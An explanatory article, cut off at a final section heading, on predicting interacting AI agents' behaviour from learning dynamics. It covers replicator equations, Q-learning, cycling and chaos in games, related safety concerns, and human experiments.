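# Predicting the behaviour of interacting AI agents from their learning dynamics

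## Why incentives alone do not settle the outcome, and how learning becomes an equation

Learning dynamics are the paths that several agents' strategies follow as each agent keeps adjusting to the results it gets. An agent here is anything that chooses actions and changes how it chooses based on the results, such as a program that sets petrol prices, a bidding bot in an advertising auction, a trading algorithm, or a language model that negotiates for its user. Most of the theory comes from game theory and reinforcement learning. Game theory studies choices whose result for each party depends on what all the parties do. Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. When several such programs share an environment, each one's learning changes the problem the others face. To predict where the group ends up, researchers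 therefore use dynamical systems theory, the mathematics physicists use to model the motion of planets and the weather.

A learning rule is the procedure by which an agent changes its behaviour after seeing results. An analyst writes all the agents' learning rules as one system of equations and works out where the solutions go from each starting point. The main difficulty is knowing when the equations still describe the agents.

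### One small game

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs to one agent, and the other's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
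| Agent defects | 1 | 0.2 |

These payoffs come from an example in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, and are divided by five so that they lie between 0 and 1.

An agent's strategy is the list of probabilities with which it takes each action, and the joint strategy is the list of all the agents' strategies. Each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (1 instead of 0.6 if the other cooperates, 0.2 instead of 0 if it defects). So both defect, and each gets 0.2. This joint strategy is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only one in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. If both cooperated, each would get three times as much. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of situation a social dilemma: every actor has an incentive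 to behave selfishly, yet all would be better off if all cooperated. Its examples include fisheries and the atmosphere.

An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best fixed action in hindsight, with the other agents' actions unchanged. Suppose the two agents cooperate for a hundred rounds. Each earns 60 but would have earned 100 by defecting every time, so each has a regret of 40. If both defect for a hundred rounds, each earns only 20 but has no regret, because cooperating against a defector earns nothing. Some learning rules guarantee that average regret shrinks towards zero against any opponent. Under such a rule, the share of rounds in which an agent cooperates in this game must also shrink towards zero, because each of those rounds adds at least 0.2 to its regret. Low regret is a good result for the individual learner, but it is a poor measure of how well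 the pair is doing.

### Why the best action for one agent does not fix the result for all

Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run value and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. For a single agent, it provably finds the best policy if the agent tries everything often enough and its learning rate falls towards zero. The proof also requires the environment to respond to the agent in the same way throughout, and this condition fails when other agents are learning too. Bloembergen and colleagues describe each agent as chasing a moving target. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) identifies three consequences. The values that the agent's estimates are moving towards change as the others learn, and its stored experience comes from a joint strategy that is no longer in use. The estimate it eventually reaches is an average over the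 others' changing behaviour, which is not the value of any fixed game.

None of this matters much in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is best whatever the other player does. In most games, the best action depends on what the others do. In the stag hunt, each of two hunters can go for a hare, which pays 3 regardless of the other's choice, or for a stag, which pays 4 if both go for it and 1 to a hunter who tries alone. The game has three Nash equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability two thirds. A hunter should choose stag exactly when it expects the other to do so more than two thirds of the time. The other's choice depends on what it has learned to expect, so even a complete description of both hunters' incentives does not determine the outcome.

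Repeating a game can create more equilibria. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma forever, with a discount factor δ that gives the value of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. Both use grim trigger, which cooperates until the other agent defects and then defects forever. Cooperating forever is worth 0.6/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth 1 now and 0.2 in every later round, or 1 + 0.2δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when δ is at least one half. At δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 1.3. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's last move, requires a δ of at least two thirds because it punishes for only one round at a time.

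The folk theorem generalises this. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) starts from each player's floor, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the floor is 0.2. For any achievable average payoffs that give every player more than their floor, the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium that yields exactly those payoffs, provided the players are patient enough. In the basic argument, everyone plays their part because anyone who deviates is held to the floor payoff from then on, and that loss outweighs the momentary gain.

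Punishing can hurt the punisher, who may therefore prefer not to do it. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by limiting the length of the punishment and resuming cooperation afterwards, which gives both players a reason to complete it. With three or more players, they need a further condition on the set of possible payoffs so that those who carried out a punishment can be rewarded for it. Cooperation also fails if both agents know which round is the last, because they defect in that round, hence in the one before, and so on back to the start.

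Cooperation in every round is therefore an equilibrium for patient players, as are defection in every round and an arrangement in which one agent averages 0.86 and the other 0.202. Garrido-Merchán concludes that saying two agents "reached an equilibrium" of this repeated game "conveys almost nothing". An experimenter who reports defection at δ = 0.4 and cooperation at δ = 0.6 may have measured only the threshold at one half. An agent that cannot condition on past rounds cannot punish, so it can sustain only the one-round equilibrium. The theorem identifies which outcomes could hold once the agents reach them, but how they would get there depends on how they learn.

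### From Cross's rule to the replicator equation

The simplest place to watch a learning rule turn into an equation is one that John Cross proposed in 1973 as a model of trial-and-error behaviour. The agent keeps only its action probabilities. It draws an action, receives a payoff r between 0 and 1, and then raises the probability of the action it took by

α · r · (1 − x),

where α is the learning rate and x is the action's current probability. The probabilities of all other actions shrink in proportion, each losing α · r times its own current value, so that the total stays at one.

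Every positive payoff, even a low one, strengthens the action that earned it. An agent that gets 0.2 from mutual defection becomes a little more likely to defect again. Under this rule, the agent does not compare actions or need to know that it is in a game.

When both agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate half the time and the learning rate is 0.1, each of the four possible outcomes has probability one quarter. If both cooperate, the agent earns 0.6 and its probability of cooperating rises by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03. If it cooperates alone, it earns nothing and the probability stays the same. If it defects alone, it earns 1 and the probability falls by 0.05. If both defect, the probability falls by 0.01. The average of the four changes is −0.0075.

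The same number comes out of a tidier calculation. Cooperation earns 0.3 on average, defection 0.6, and the agent's overall average is 0.45. Cooperation is 0.15 below average, and 0.1 × 0.5 × (−0.15) = −0.0075. This works in general. Write xᵢ for the probability of action i, uᵢ for its expected payoff given what the others are currently doing, and ū for the agent's average payoff, the sum of all the xⱼuⱼ. Action i gains αuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) when the agent plays it, which happens with probability xᵢ, and loses αuⱼxᵢ whenever the agent plays some other action j. Hence

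expected change in xᵢ = xᵢ · αuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − (sum over j ≠ i of xⱼ · αuⱼxᵢ) = α xᵢ (uᵢ − ū).

The comparison with the average, absent from the rule itself, appears because every action's gain is every other action's loss.

Now make α very small and count time in units of 1/α rounds. The jumps blur into a smooth motion:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū).

This is the replicator equation, with one copy for each action of each agent. Biologists had introduced it long before to describe how a type's share of a population grows when its fitness exceeds the average. In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved that the learning process converges to this equation in the continuous-time limit, and presented the result as a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory. In this interpretation, the population corresponds to a single agent, and the shares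 of the types correspond to the agent's action probabilities.

In the prisoner's dilemma, with x and y for the two agents' probabilities of cooperating, the equation becomes

dx/dt = −0.2 · x (1 − x)(1 + y).

The right-hand side is negative when x is strictly between 0 and 1, so cooperation declines from every mixed starting point. The equation also gives the speed of the decline, which the Nash equilibrium does not. Two agents that start at x = 0.5 take about 8.7 units of time to reach x = 0.1. That is 87 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1 and 8,700 at a rate of 0.001.

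### Q-learning and the pull towards random play

Cross's rule adjusts probabilities directly. Q-learning adjusts estimates of value and derives its choices from them. In an environment with several states the update after taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′ is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ],

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over the actions available in s′. In a one-round game without states, an agent that attends only to the immediate reward uses the shorter form Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)], which moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the latest payoff.

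The agent also needs to explore, which means deliberately trying actions that do not currently look best. The two most common methods are ε-greedy and softmax exploration. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value except in a small fraction ε of rounds, when it picks at random. Under softmax exploration, it plays each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ is the temperature. At a high temperature, all actions are nearly equally likely. Near zero, the agent almost always plays the action with the highest estimated value.

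For softmax learners Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, derived the counterpart of the replicator equation. The softmax formula ties the growth rate of a probability to the change in its Q-value relative to the average change. Each Q-value moves at a rate proportional to uᵢ − Qᵢ, and differences between Q-values are just τ times differences between the logarithms of the probabilities. Substituting, and choosing the unit of time so that α drops out, gives

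dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ/τ)(uᵢ − ū) − xᵢ (ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ).

The left part is the replicator equation multiplied by 1/τ. The right part does not depend on payoffs. It raises the probability of any action whose log-probability is below the average and lowers the rest. This pulls play towards uniform randomness, and the pull on an action gets stronger as the action gets rarer. Tuyls and colleagues kept the biological names for the two parts, selection and mutation.

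The balance between these forces changes where learning settles. In the prisoner's dilemma at temperature τ = 1, the two learners settle at cooperating about 43 percent of the time. This falls to near 10 percent at τ = 0.1 and below 2 percent at τ = 0.05. None of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, though they approach it as the temperature falls. The agents cooperate more at high temperature because they choose more randomly, not because they have overcome the dilemma.

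Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derived an equation of the same form in a different way. Their agents add up past rewards, let the total decay at a steady rate, and choose actions by softmax. The decay produces the pull towards random play. Without it, the extra term vanishes, leaving the plain replicator equation. The learning rule is then multiplicative weights, in which each round multiplies an action's weight by an exponential of its payoff. Cross's rule and multiplicative weights therefore have the same limit, although their formulas look quite different.

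### What the derivation takes for granted

The first requirement is small learning steps, and the worked example shows why. Over ten rounds at a learning rate of 0.1, cooperation falls by about 0.075 on average, but the typical random scatter around that average is about 0.09, so cooperation could easily rise in a single run. Over a thousand rounds at a rate of 0.001, the average fall is the same, but the scatter is only about 0.009. When Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners at this smaller rate in three games, the learning paths matched those of the replicator equation.

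Large learning steps can change the outcome agents reach, as well as add noise. At a learning rate of 1, as in Cross's original version, two agents that each start with a one-half probability of cooperating have roughly a 12 percent chance of cooperating in every round, because each success makes both much more likely to cooperate again. Under the replicator equation, this outcome has zero probability. At a learning rate of 0.1, the probability that both cooperate in every round is about one in 300 million.

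That chance never quite reaches zero, which is one reason the convergence theorem covers only a fixed, finite period. Ianni points out this limit in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement* and partly overcomes it by showing that the error stays under control over any length of time near a strict Nash equilibrium, where any player who changes strategy alone does worse. Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium, but the equilibrium of a game like matching pennies is not, so its long-run behaviour needs separate treatment.

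The next assumption is that interaction and learning happen on separate time scales. Sato and Crutchfield explicitly assume that learning is very slow compared with interaction, so each agent's strategy is practically constant while the other samples it. The average payoff uᵢ can therefore replace the single payoff that the agent actually received. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) extends this idea to games with changing environments, where the state of the environment settles into its long-run pattern on the fast scale while Q-values drift on the slow one.

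Plain Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken, so estimates for rarely played actions lag behind, and the equation with the exploration term only approximates the learner's behaviour. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning, a modified version of the algorithm, matches the equation exactly. It divides each update by the probability of the action, so rarely played actions get larger updates that make up for being less frequent. The equation fits ε-greedy learners even less well than plain Q-learning, because their strategy stays fixed while the ranking of the Q-values stays the same and jumps when two of them swap places. An analyst therefore has to track the Q-values themselves, since the probabilities no longer change smoothly.

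The agents in these derivations also choose independently and remember the last round only through its effect on their probabilities or values. They cannot play grim trigger, so they cannot reach most of the equilibria in the folk theorem. They can be given a memory of one round, but each agent's strategy then needs a separate probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes, and the system grows from two dimensions to eight. Barfuss and colleagues name low-dimensional environments and deterministic equations as the two idealisations of the whole approach, and agents built on neural networks depart from both.

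### Words for where learning goes

When two agents each have two actions, their joint strategy is a point in a square, with each agent's probability of choosing its first action along one axis. The equations assign every point an arrow showing how fast and in what direction learning moves it. A rest point is a point where the arrow has zero length, so the strategies don't change.

An attractor is a set of joint strategies that nearby paths approach and then stay near. The simplest kind is a single point, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. When there are several attractors, each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. The starting point determines which attractor learning reaches, much as the side of a mountain ridge on which rain lands determines which sea it reaches.

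The stag hunt has two basins, and the replicator equation gives the exact boundary between them. The boundary is a curve that runs from corner to corner through the mixed equilibrium, and every other point on it satisfies x²(1 − x) = y²(1 − y) with x ≠ y. If one agent starts by hunting stag half the time, the other must start above 81 percent for both to end up hunting stag. Over the whole square, about 26 percent of starting points lead to the stag and 74 percent to the hare, although both agents prefer the stag. A list of the Nash equilibria doesn't include these proportions.

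The share of starting points that lead to each equilibrium depends on the learning rule as much as on the game. In *Basins of Attraction*, Golman and Page compared replicator learning with best-response learning, in which agents switch to whatever action is best against current play. They found games in which the two rules' basins for the same equilibrium barely overlap, so nearly every starting point leads to a different result depending on how the agents learn. In *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, Golman shows that a population containing both kinds of learner can reach outcomes that one would not expect from either kind alone.

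Learning may also never settle. A cycle is a path that returns to where it began and repeats. A pendulum clock has an attracting cycle, because its swing returns to its usual width after a nudge. A frictionless pendulum keeps whatever width the nudge gave it, so it has no attractor. Sato and Crutchfield's equations behave like the frictionless pendulum when memory is perfect, and memory decay acts like friction. Zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, are the standard example of games in which learners cycle. Cycles are easy to miss in practice because, as Garrido-Merchán warns, a training run's reward curve can be perfectly flat while the strategies keep cycling.

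How often learning settles depends on the payoffs. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) ran replicator learning on games with ten actions per player, and 8.6 percent of them converged within 100,000 steps. The researchers then adjusted the payoffs to turn each game into a potential game, in which a single quantity rises whenever any agent improves its own position. With the adjusted payoffs, 96.6 percent converged.

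Chaos is bounded motion that never repeats and in which tiny initial differences grow until long-run prediction fails, even without any randomness. Two corks dropped side by side into a rapid stay between the same banks, but after a while you can't tell where one is from the position of the other. The Lyapunov exponent, usually written λ, measures how fast such paths separate. A small initial gap d grows on average like d · exp(λt), so neighbouring paths move apart if λ is positive and draw together if it is negative.

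If λ is 0.1 per round, an error grows tenfold every 23 rounds, so measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only 69 rounds. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives weather as the familiar example, where the sensitivity that Edward Lorenz found in 1963 limits how far ahead forecasts can reach, however accurate the data. Some features of chaotic motion can still be predicted, because the region it stays within and how often it visits each part can be quite stable.

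The last term is bifurcation, an abrupt change in the set of attractors when a parameter changes slightly. For example, at a temperature of 0.32, softmax learners in the stag hunt still have an attractor at which both hunt stag about 89 percent of the time. Just above that temperature the attractor disappears, and the same pair ends up hunting stag about 0.2 percent of the time, even though their payoffs have not changed. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) attributes the general result to Leonardos and Piliouras, who showed that exploration can alter which equilibria are stable.

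### Why safety researchers want the analysis

Most safety testing examines one AI system at a time, often a frozen copy. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, argue that this misses risks that exist only when systems adapt to one another. They list "destabilising dynamics" among seven risk factors and describe it in the terms above. If agents do not adapt, the variables are their actions and the state of the environment, but if they do, their strategies themselves become variables, and learning rates and other settings become the system's parameters.

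Their best-known example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading volume ran at almost eight times the previous day's level. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. The crash is weak evidence about learning, since the algorithms could have behaved this way without changing their strategies during those minutes. It does show how quickly automated agents can react to one another's actions, and how little time that leaves a human supervisor to intervene. Their example of automated bidders in second-price auctions is more relevant. Economists designed those auctions so that bidding one's true value is always best, but even with that incentive, the bidders' adjustments can be unstable and never settle on truthful bids.

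According to the report, chaos appears in many models of multi-agent learning and can become the norm as the number of agents grows, but there were no known cases in frontier AI systems when it was written. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) has since come closest, finding positive Lyapunov exponents, with no repeating period, in a language model that receives its own output back as continuous numbers instead of words. That experiment involved a single model that was not learning, so whether chaos occurs in groups of adapting frontier systems remains an open question.

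Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most of the research concerns small abstract games and simple learning algorithms. Even so, several of the safeguards they propose act on quantities that appear in the equations. Regulators could limit the size and frequency of learning updates, in effect capping the learning rate. They could also require or forbid synchronised updates across systems, pause interactions, or make agents revert to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses a threshold. In small cases, researchers can use the equations to work out whether a given cap would stabilise a given system. Hammond and colleagues also call for a different kind of documentation, because the usual "model card" describes a single trained system before release, and an agent that keeps learning among other learners will soon differ from that description.

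## Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where learners keep circling

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins 1 from player B if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium has both players showing heads half the time, because any other mix gives the opponent a reply that wins on average. Learning could settle only at this equilibrium, but replicator learners that start with any other mix of heads and tails never reach it.

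### A distance that stays the same

Let p be A's probability of heads and q be B's. Heads earns A an average of 2q − 1 and tails earns the opposite, so the replicator equation becomes

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1) and dq/dt = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

If both start out favouring heads, A shifts further towards heads while B shifts towards tails. Once B favours tails, A shifts towards tails too. Once A also favours tails, B shifts back towards heads, A follows, and the cycle repeats.

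To check whether play ever approaches 50:50, we can measure how far each strategy is from equilibrium using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a strategy x and equilibrium x*, this is the sum of x*ᵢ ln(x*ᵢ/xᵢ) over the actions. It is zero when the two are equal and grows without limit as the probability in x of any action played in x* approaches zero. For a 50:50 equilibrium, A's divergence is −½ ln(4p(1 − p)), and B's is the same formula with q in place of p. Under the equations above, A's divergence changes at the rate (2p − 1)(2q − 1) and B's at minus that rate, so their sum never changes.

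This determines the whole orbit, because p(1 − p)q(1 − q) must stay constant. Two players who each start at 60 percent heads will swing between 36 and 64 percent forever. The same cancellation occurs in any zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium (one that uses every action). A player's divergence grows at the rate at which its current strategy outperforms its equilibrium strategy, and in these games the players' advantages add up to zero.

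Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, extended the result to a large family of rules called follow the regularised leader. Such an agent adds up what each action would have earned so far, then plays the mix of actions that maximises the total minus a penalty for lopsided mixes. One choice of penalty gives multiplicative weights, whose continuous-time limit is the replicator equation, and another gives a form of gradient ascent. The result holds even if the players use different penalties.

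With more than two actions, the paths need not be closed loops, so Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved a slightly weaker property called Poincaré recurrence. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The proof tracks play in the space of differences between the actions' running totals. Because an action's payoff depends only on what the opponent does, a set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves through this space. The conserved distance keeps the set bounded. Poincaré's 1890 recurrence theorem then implies that almost every path comes back.

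The learners drop any actions that are not part of an equilibrium and circle among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomising. The result also holds for networks of agents in which each connected pair plays a zero-sum game.

### What a finite step does to the orbit

Real programs update in rounds. Multiplicative weights with step size η is easiest to follow through the log-odds of heads, which for A are ln(p/(1 − p)). Each round, A's log-odds rise by 2η(2q − 1) and B's fall by 2η(2p − 1), assuming each player learns what both of its actions would earn on average against the other's current mix.

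If η = 0.5 and both players start with a 60 percent chance of playing heads, each has log-odds of 0.405. In the first round, A's log-odds rise by 0.2 to 0.605, a 64.7 percent chance of heads, and B's fall by 0.2 to 0.205, a 55.1 percent chance. In the second round, A's log-odds rise by only 0.102, because B is now closer to 50 percent, while B's fall by 0.294.

| Round | A shows heads | B shows heads | Distance to equilibrium |
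|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0.041 |
| 1 | 64.7% | 55.1% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 67.0% | 47.8% | 0.062 |
| 3 | 66.0% | 39.5% | 0.077 |
| 4 | 61.1% | 32.1% | 0.094 |
| 5 | 52.4% | 27.5% | 0.115 |
| 10 | 19.8% | 67.1% | 0.289 |
| 15 | 85.2% | 81.1% | 0.585 |

By round 15 the players have gone once around and both favour heads again, but the distance is fourteen times what it was.

The learners spiral outward because they move in finite steps. The replicator path is a closed curve of constant distance, but each step follows the tangent to that curve and so lands outside it. Near the centre, each round multiplies the distance by about 1 + η². A smaller step slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. At η = 0.01, a lap takes about 630 rounds and increases the distance by about 6.5 percent.

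Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this outward drift happens in every zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, and that it can persist even when step sizes shrink over time. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proved that the discrete rule does not inherit the replicator equation's behaviour at any constant step size, and noted that some researchers had expected it to. Play goes to the boundary, where the players put nearly all their probability on one side of the coin or the other. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) analyses a randomised version of the rule, which also ends up at the boundary.

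The equation predicts the next cycle or two well, but its error always builds up in the same direction, so its long-run predictions are poor.

### Right on average

Under these rules, the average of each player's strategies over all rounds so far converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games, and textbooks often describe this as the rules themselves converging. In the replicator orbit, A's log-odds change at the rate 2(2q − 1) and return to their starting value after a full lap. So 2q − 1 must average zero over the lap, which means B shows heads exactly half the time.

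The general argument uses regret. In any zero-sum game, the sum of the two players' average regrets equals the total they could gain by deviating from the pair of average strategies, because the payoffs they actually received cancel. If average regret goes to zero, that pair therefore approaches equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in continuous time, average regret falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the time elapsed, whatever the opponent does. They also note that convergent, recurrent and even chaotic systems can have equally good regret, so you can't infer from a regret bound which kind of system you have. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) proves that average regret can vanish even while play moves outwards, for gradient steps of fixed size in games where each player has two actions.

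In the worked example, the probability of heads over rounds 0 to 14 averages 47 percent for A and 54 percent for B. Both averages are close to the equilibrium value of 50 percent, but individual rounds can be far from it. In round 13, B shows heads with probability 88 percent, and an opponent who knew this could expect to win 0.77 per round by showing heads too. If B had played the equilibrium strategy, no opponent could have expected to win anything.

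A learner's strategy can be balanced on average but predictable at each moment. A guard who watches the north gate from January to June and the south gate from July to December splits the year evenly, but a burglar who knows the schedule can always use the unwatched gate. The average is the right thing to look at if an operator computes it and then deploys it as a fixed strategy, which is a good way to solve a zero-sum game. It is of little use for predicting agents that learn while in use, because others face the current strategy on any given day.

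### Rules that do settle

A small change to the learning rule removes the spiral. An optimistic learner counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts those from the round before, which amounts to assuming that payoffs will change next round by as much as they just did. With the same start and step size of 0.5, the optimistic version of multiplicative weights leaves A at 49.2 percent and B at 50.5 percent after 15 rounds, compared with 85 and 81 percent under the plain rule.

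Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, explain why optimistic learning works. If a learner could update using the next round's payoffs, its steps would land inside the curve of constant distance, for the same reason that ordinary steps land outside it. No learner can know those payoffs in advance, but a forecast of them comes close enough. They prove convergence at an exponential rate in harmonic games, a many-player class that includes zero-sum games with fully mixed equilibria, for small steps and under a mild regularity condition.

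Orabona (2026) writes in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* that Popov proved in 1980 that optimistic gradient steps converge, and that the result was so little known that later researchers published weaker versions. Daskalakis and Panageas gave the first convergence proof for optimistic multiplicative weights in *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018), for zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. Orabona removed the uniqueness condition. In matching pennies, his theorem covers step sizes below one third. The run above converges even though its step size is outside that range.

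Cai and colleagues showed in 2024 that optimistic multiplicative weights can take arbitrarily long to converge. For any number of rounds, there is a game with two actions per player in which play is still far from equilibrium at the end. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) attribute this to equilibria in which some action is played very rarely. Play then spends many rounds near the boundary, where even large changes in the log-odds barely change the probabilities, so its distance from equilibrium hardly shrinks.

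These theorems also assume that every player uses an optimistic rule and sees how each of its actions would have done. A bidding bot that sees only the result of the bid it made doesn't meet the second assumption. The recurrence theorem still holds for the rules it covers.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

With three actions each, the orbits can become much less regular. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied replicator learners playing rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1. They changed only the score for ties, which gives the first player ε and the second −ε. Their example is two broadcasters competing for a time slot, with an audience that prefers sports to news, news to drama and drama to sports. If both show the same thing, the better producer gets more viewers. The game is still zero-sum, and its only equilibrium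 is still for both players to choose each action with probability one third.

They then measured the largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which neighbouring paths separate, from several starting points. The first player always begins with 50 percent rock, but the split of the rest between paper and scissors varies. The second player always begins with 50 percent rock, 25 percent paper and 25 percent scissors.

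| First player's initial share of paper | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 3% | 0 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 4% | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero here means a value too small to distinguish from zero. In the ordinary game, where ties are worth nothing, the motion is regular from every starting point tested. When ties favour one side, some starting points lead to chaotic motion, and the regular and chaotic paths are so finely interwoven that one can't predict which kind an arbitrary starting point will give.

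*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* points out that the distance to equilibrium stays constant even on the chaotic paths. An observer could therefore always know how far the players are from equilibrium without knowing which strategies they are playing. The players' average payoff is also the same as at equilibrium, but their payoffs on single steps vary more, so a risk-averse player would prefer the equilibrium.

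Sato and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners must end up either at equilibrium or in chaos, because an agent that can extrapolate will exploit any regular pattern in its opponent's learning. But the chaos in their own table would give a learner little protection from such an agent. At an exponent of 0.049, an error of a tenth of a percentage point takes about 94 units of time to grow to ten points, and a small lap around the equilibrium takes about 11. A rival with decent measurements could therefore predict the learner's play several laps ahead.

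The analysis so far assumes perfect memory. Sato and Crutchfield also studied the game with memories that decay by 1 percent per unit of time. This forgetting pulls the agents towards random play, which is the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. When the game is zero-sum or nearly so, the agents can then reach the equilibrium.

In versions of rock-paper-scissors that were not zero-sum, the learning dynamics could have either an attracting cycle or a chaotic attractor. When the first player gained 0.5 from a tie, the cycle appeared if the second player gained 0.025 and the chaotic attractor appeared if the second player lost 0.365. The largest Lyapunov exponent was positive, indicating chaos, over a substantial part of the range of tie payoffs tested.

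### Shapley's example

In 1964, Lloyd Shapley published the first example of learning that fails to find an equilibrium. He used fictitious play, in which each player picks the best reply to the other's average behaviour so far. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) describes how his example upset the widespread belief that learning was the natural justification for Nash equilibrium.

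In one version of the game, both players choose a number from 1 to 3. The first player earns 1 if the numbers match. The second earns 1 if their number is one ahead of the first player's, with 1 counting as one ahead of 3. Otherwise neither earns anything. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, but fictitious play spirals away from it and into a loop of six outcomes. From 1–1, the second player moves to 2, the first follows, the second moves to 3, and so on.

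This is worse than matching pennies because the averages don't converge either. Each run of the same outcome is longer than the one before by a roughly constant factor, so the latest run always makes up a sizeable share of the whole history and keeps shifting the average. For two-player games with a fully mixed equilibrium, Biggar and Papadimitriou report that when fictitious play follows a stable loop, the average converges to equilibrium if the loop has four outcomes, as in matching pennies, but not if it has more. The players don't lose by cycling in this version of the game, because one of them earns 1 at every point on the loop, whereas at equilibrium they earn two thirds between them.

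### Do people circle?

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) tested these ideas on groups of eight students. Each student played against the group's average strategy, and a coloured map on the screen showed what every possible mix would currently earn. They ran 11 sessions, each with 25 three-minute periods.

The experiment used three versions of rock-paper-scissors with the same equilibrium (25 percent rock, 25 percent paper, 50 percent scissors) and the same equilibrium payoff of 48 points. In the stable version, a win pays 60, 60 or 30 points more than a tie, depending on the moves, and a loss pays 12, 12 or 6 points less. In theory, play spirals into equilibrium if players drift towards their best reply. An unstable version swaps the two sets of numbers, so a loss subtracts more points than a win adds, and play should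 approach a triangular loop like Shapley's. Average play on that loop is about 24 percent rock, 31 percent paper and 45 percent scissors, with a payoff of 51.1 points. The third version is also unstable, but play should circle in the opposite direction.

When students could adjust continuously, their play circled in the predicted directions. Cycles were larger in the unstable games. In those games, average play was closer to the average of the loop than to the Nash equilibrium, and average payoffs were between 48.8 and 50.7, significantly above 48 in every condition. In the stable game, the Nash equilibrium described average play fairly well, although formal tests rejected it.

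Contrary to the learning theory, cycles in the stable game shrank but did not die out, and play was still about 0.1 from equilibrium in later periods. In the unstable games, the observed cycles were smaller even than the triangular loop, whereas the replicator equation predicts cycles that grow to the boundary. A model in which people choose their best replies imprecisely fits better. Cason and colleagues gave their subjects about as much help as possible in seeing the best reply, so the result may not carry over to players who have to work it out themselves.

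It is less clear whether play cycles when everyone moves at once in separate rounds. Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles in the stable game under those conditions. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, corrected two errors in the counting method and found some cycles, but only when they counted around a point near the average of actual play instead of the equilibrium. Even then, the cycle was weak where students had to choose a single action, with 4.1 crossings one way and 3.3 the other. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) provides better evidence, reporting persistent cycles in the population when randomly paired people played in separate rounds.

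## Route choice, where more traffic turns learning chaotic

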